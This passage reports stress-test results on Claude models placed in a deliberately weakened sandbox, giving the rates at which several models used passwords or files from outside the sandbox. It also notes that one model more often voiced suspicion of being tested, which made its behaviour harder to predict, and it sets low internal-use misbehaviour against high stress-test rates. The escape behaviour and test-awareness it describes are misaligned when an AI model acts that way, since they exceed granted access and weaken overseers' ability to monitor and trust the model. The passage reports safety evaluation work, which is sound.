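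The newest figures come from a stress test reported in Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic ran its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to keep an agent away from other systems. Most of the scenarios could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5 used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21%, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. The last two rates are roughly 59 and 56 scenarios, so the difference between them is well within sampling noise. The fall from 21% to 3.1% is far too large to be chance, but Mythos 5.2 also expressed suspicion of being tested more often than earlier Claude models, which Anthropic says makes its real behaviour harder to predict.

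Mythos 5 is the only model here with figures for both internal use and the stress test. It misbehaved in roughly 0.01% of completions or fewer during internal use and in 39% of stress-test scenarios. Both figures can be right, because the units differ and the stress test was designed to make escape tempting, but neither could have been calculated from the other.
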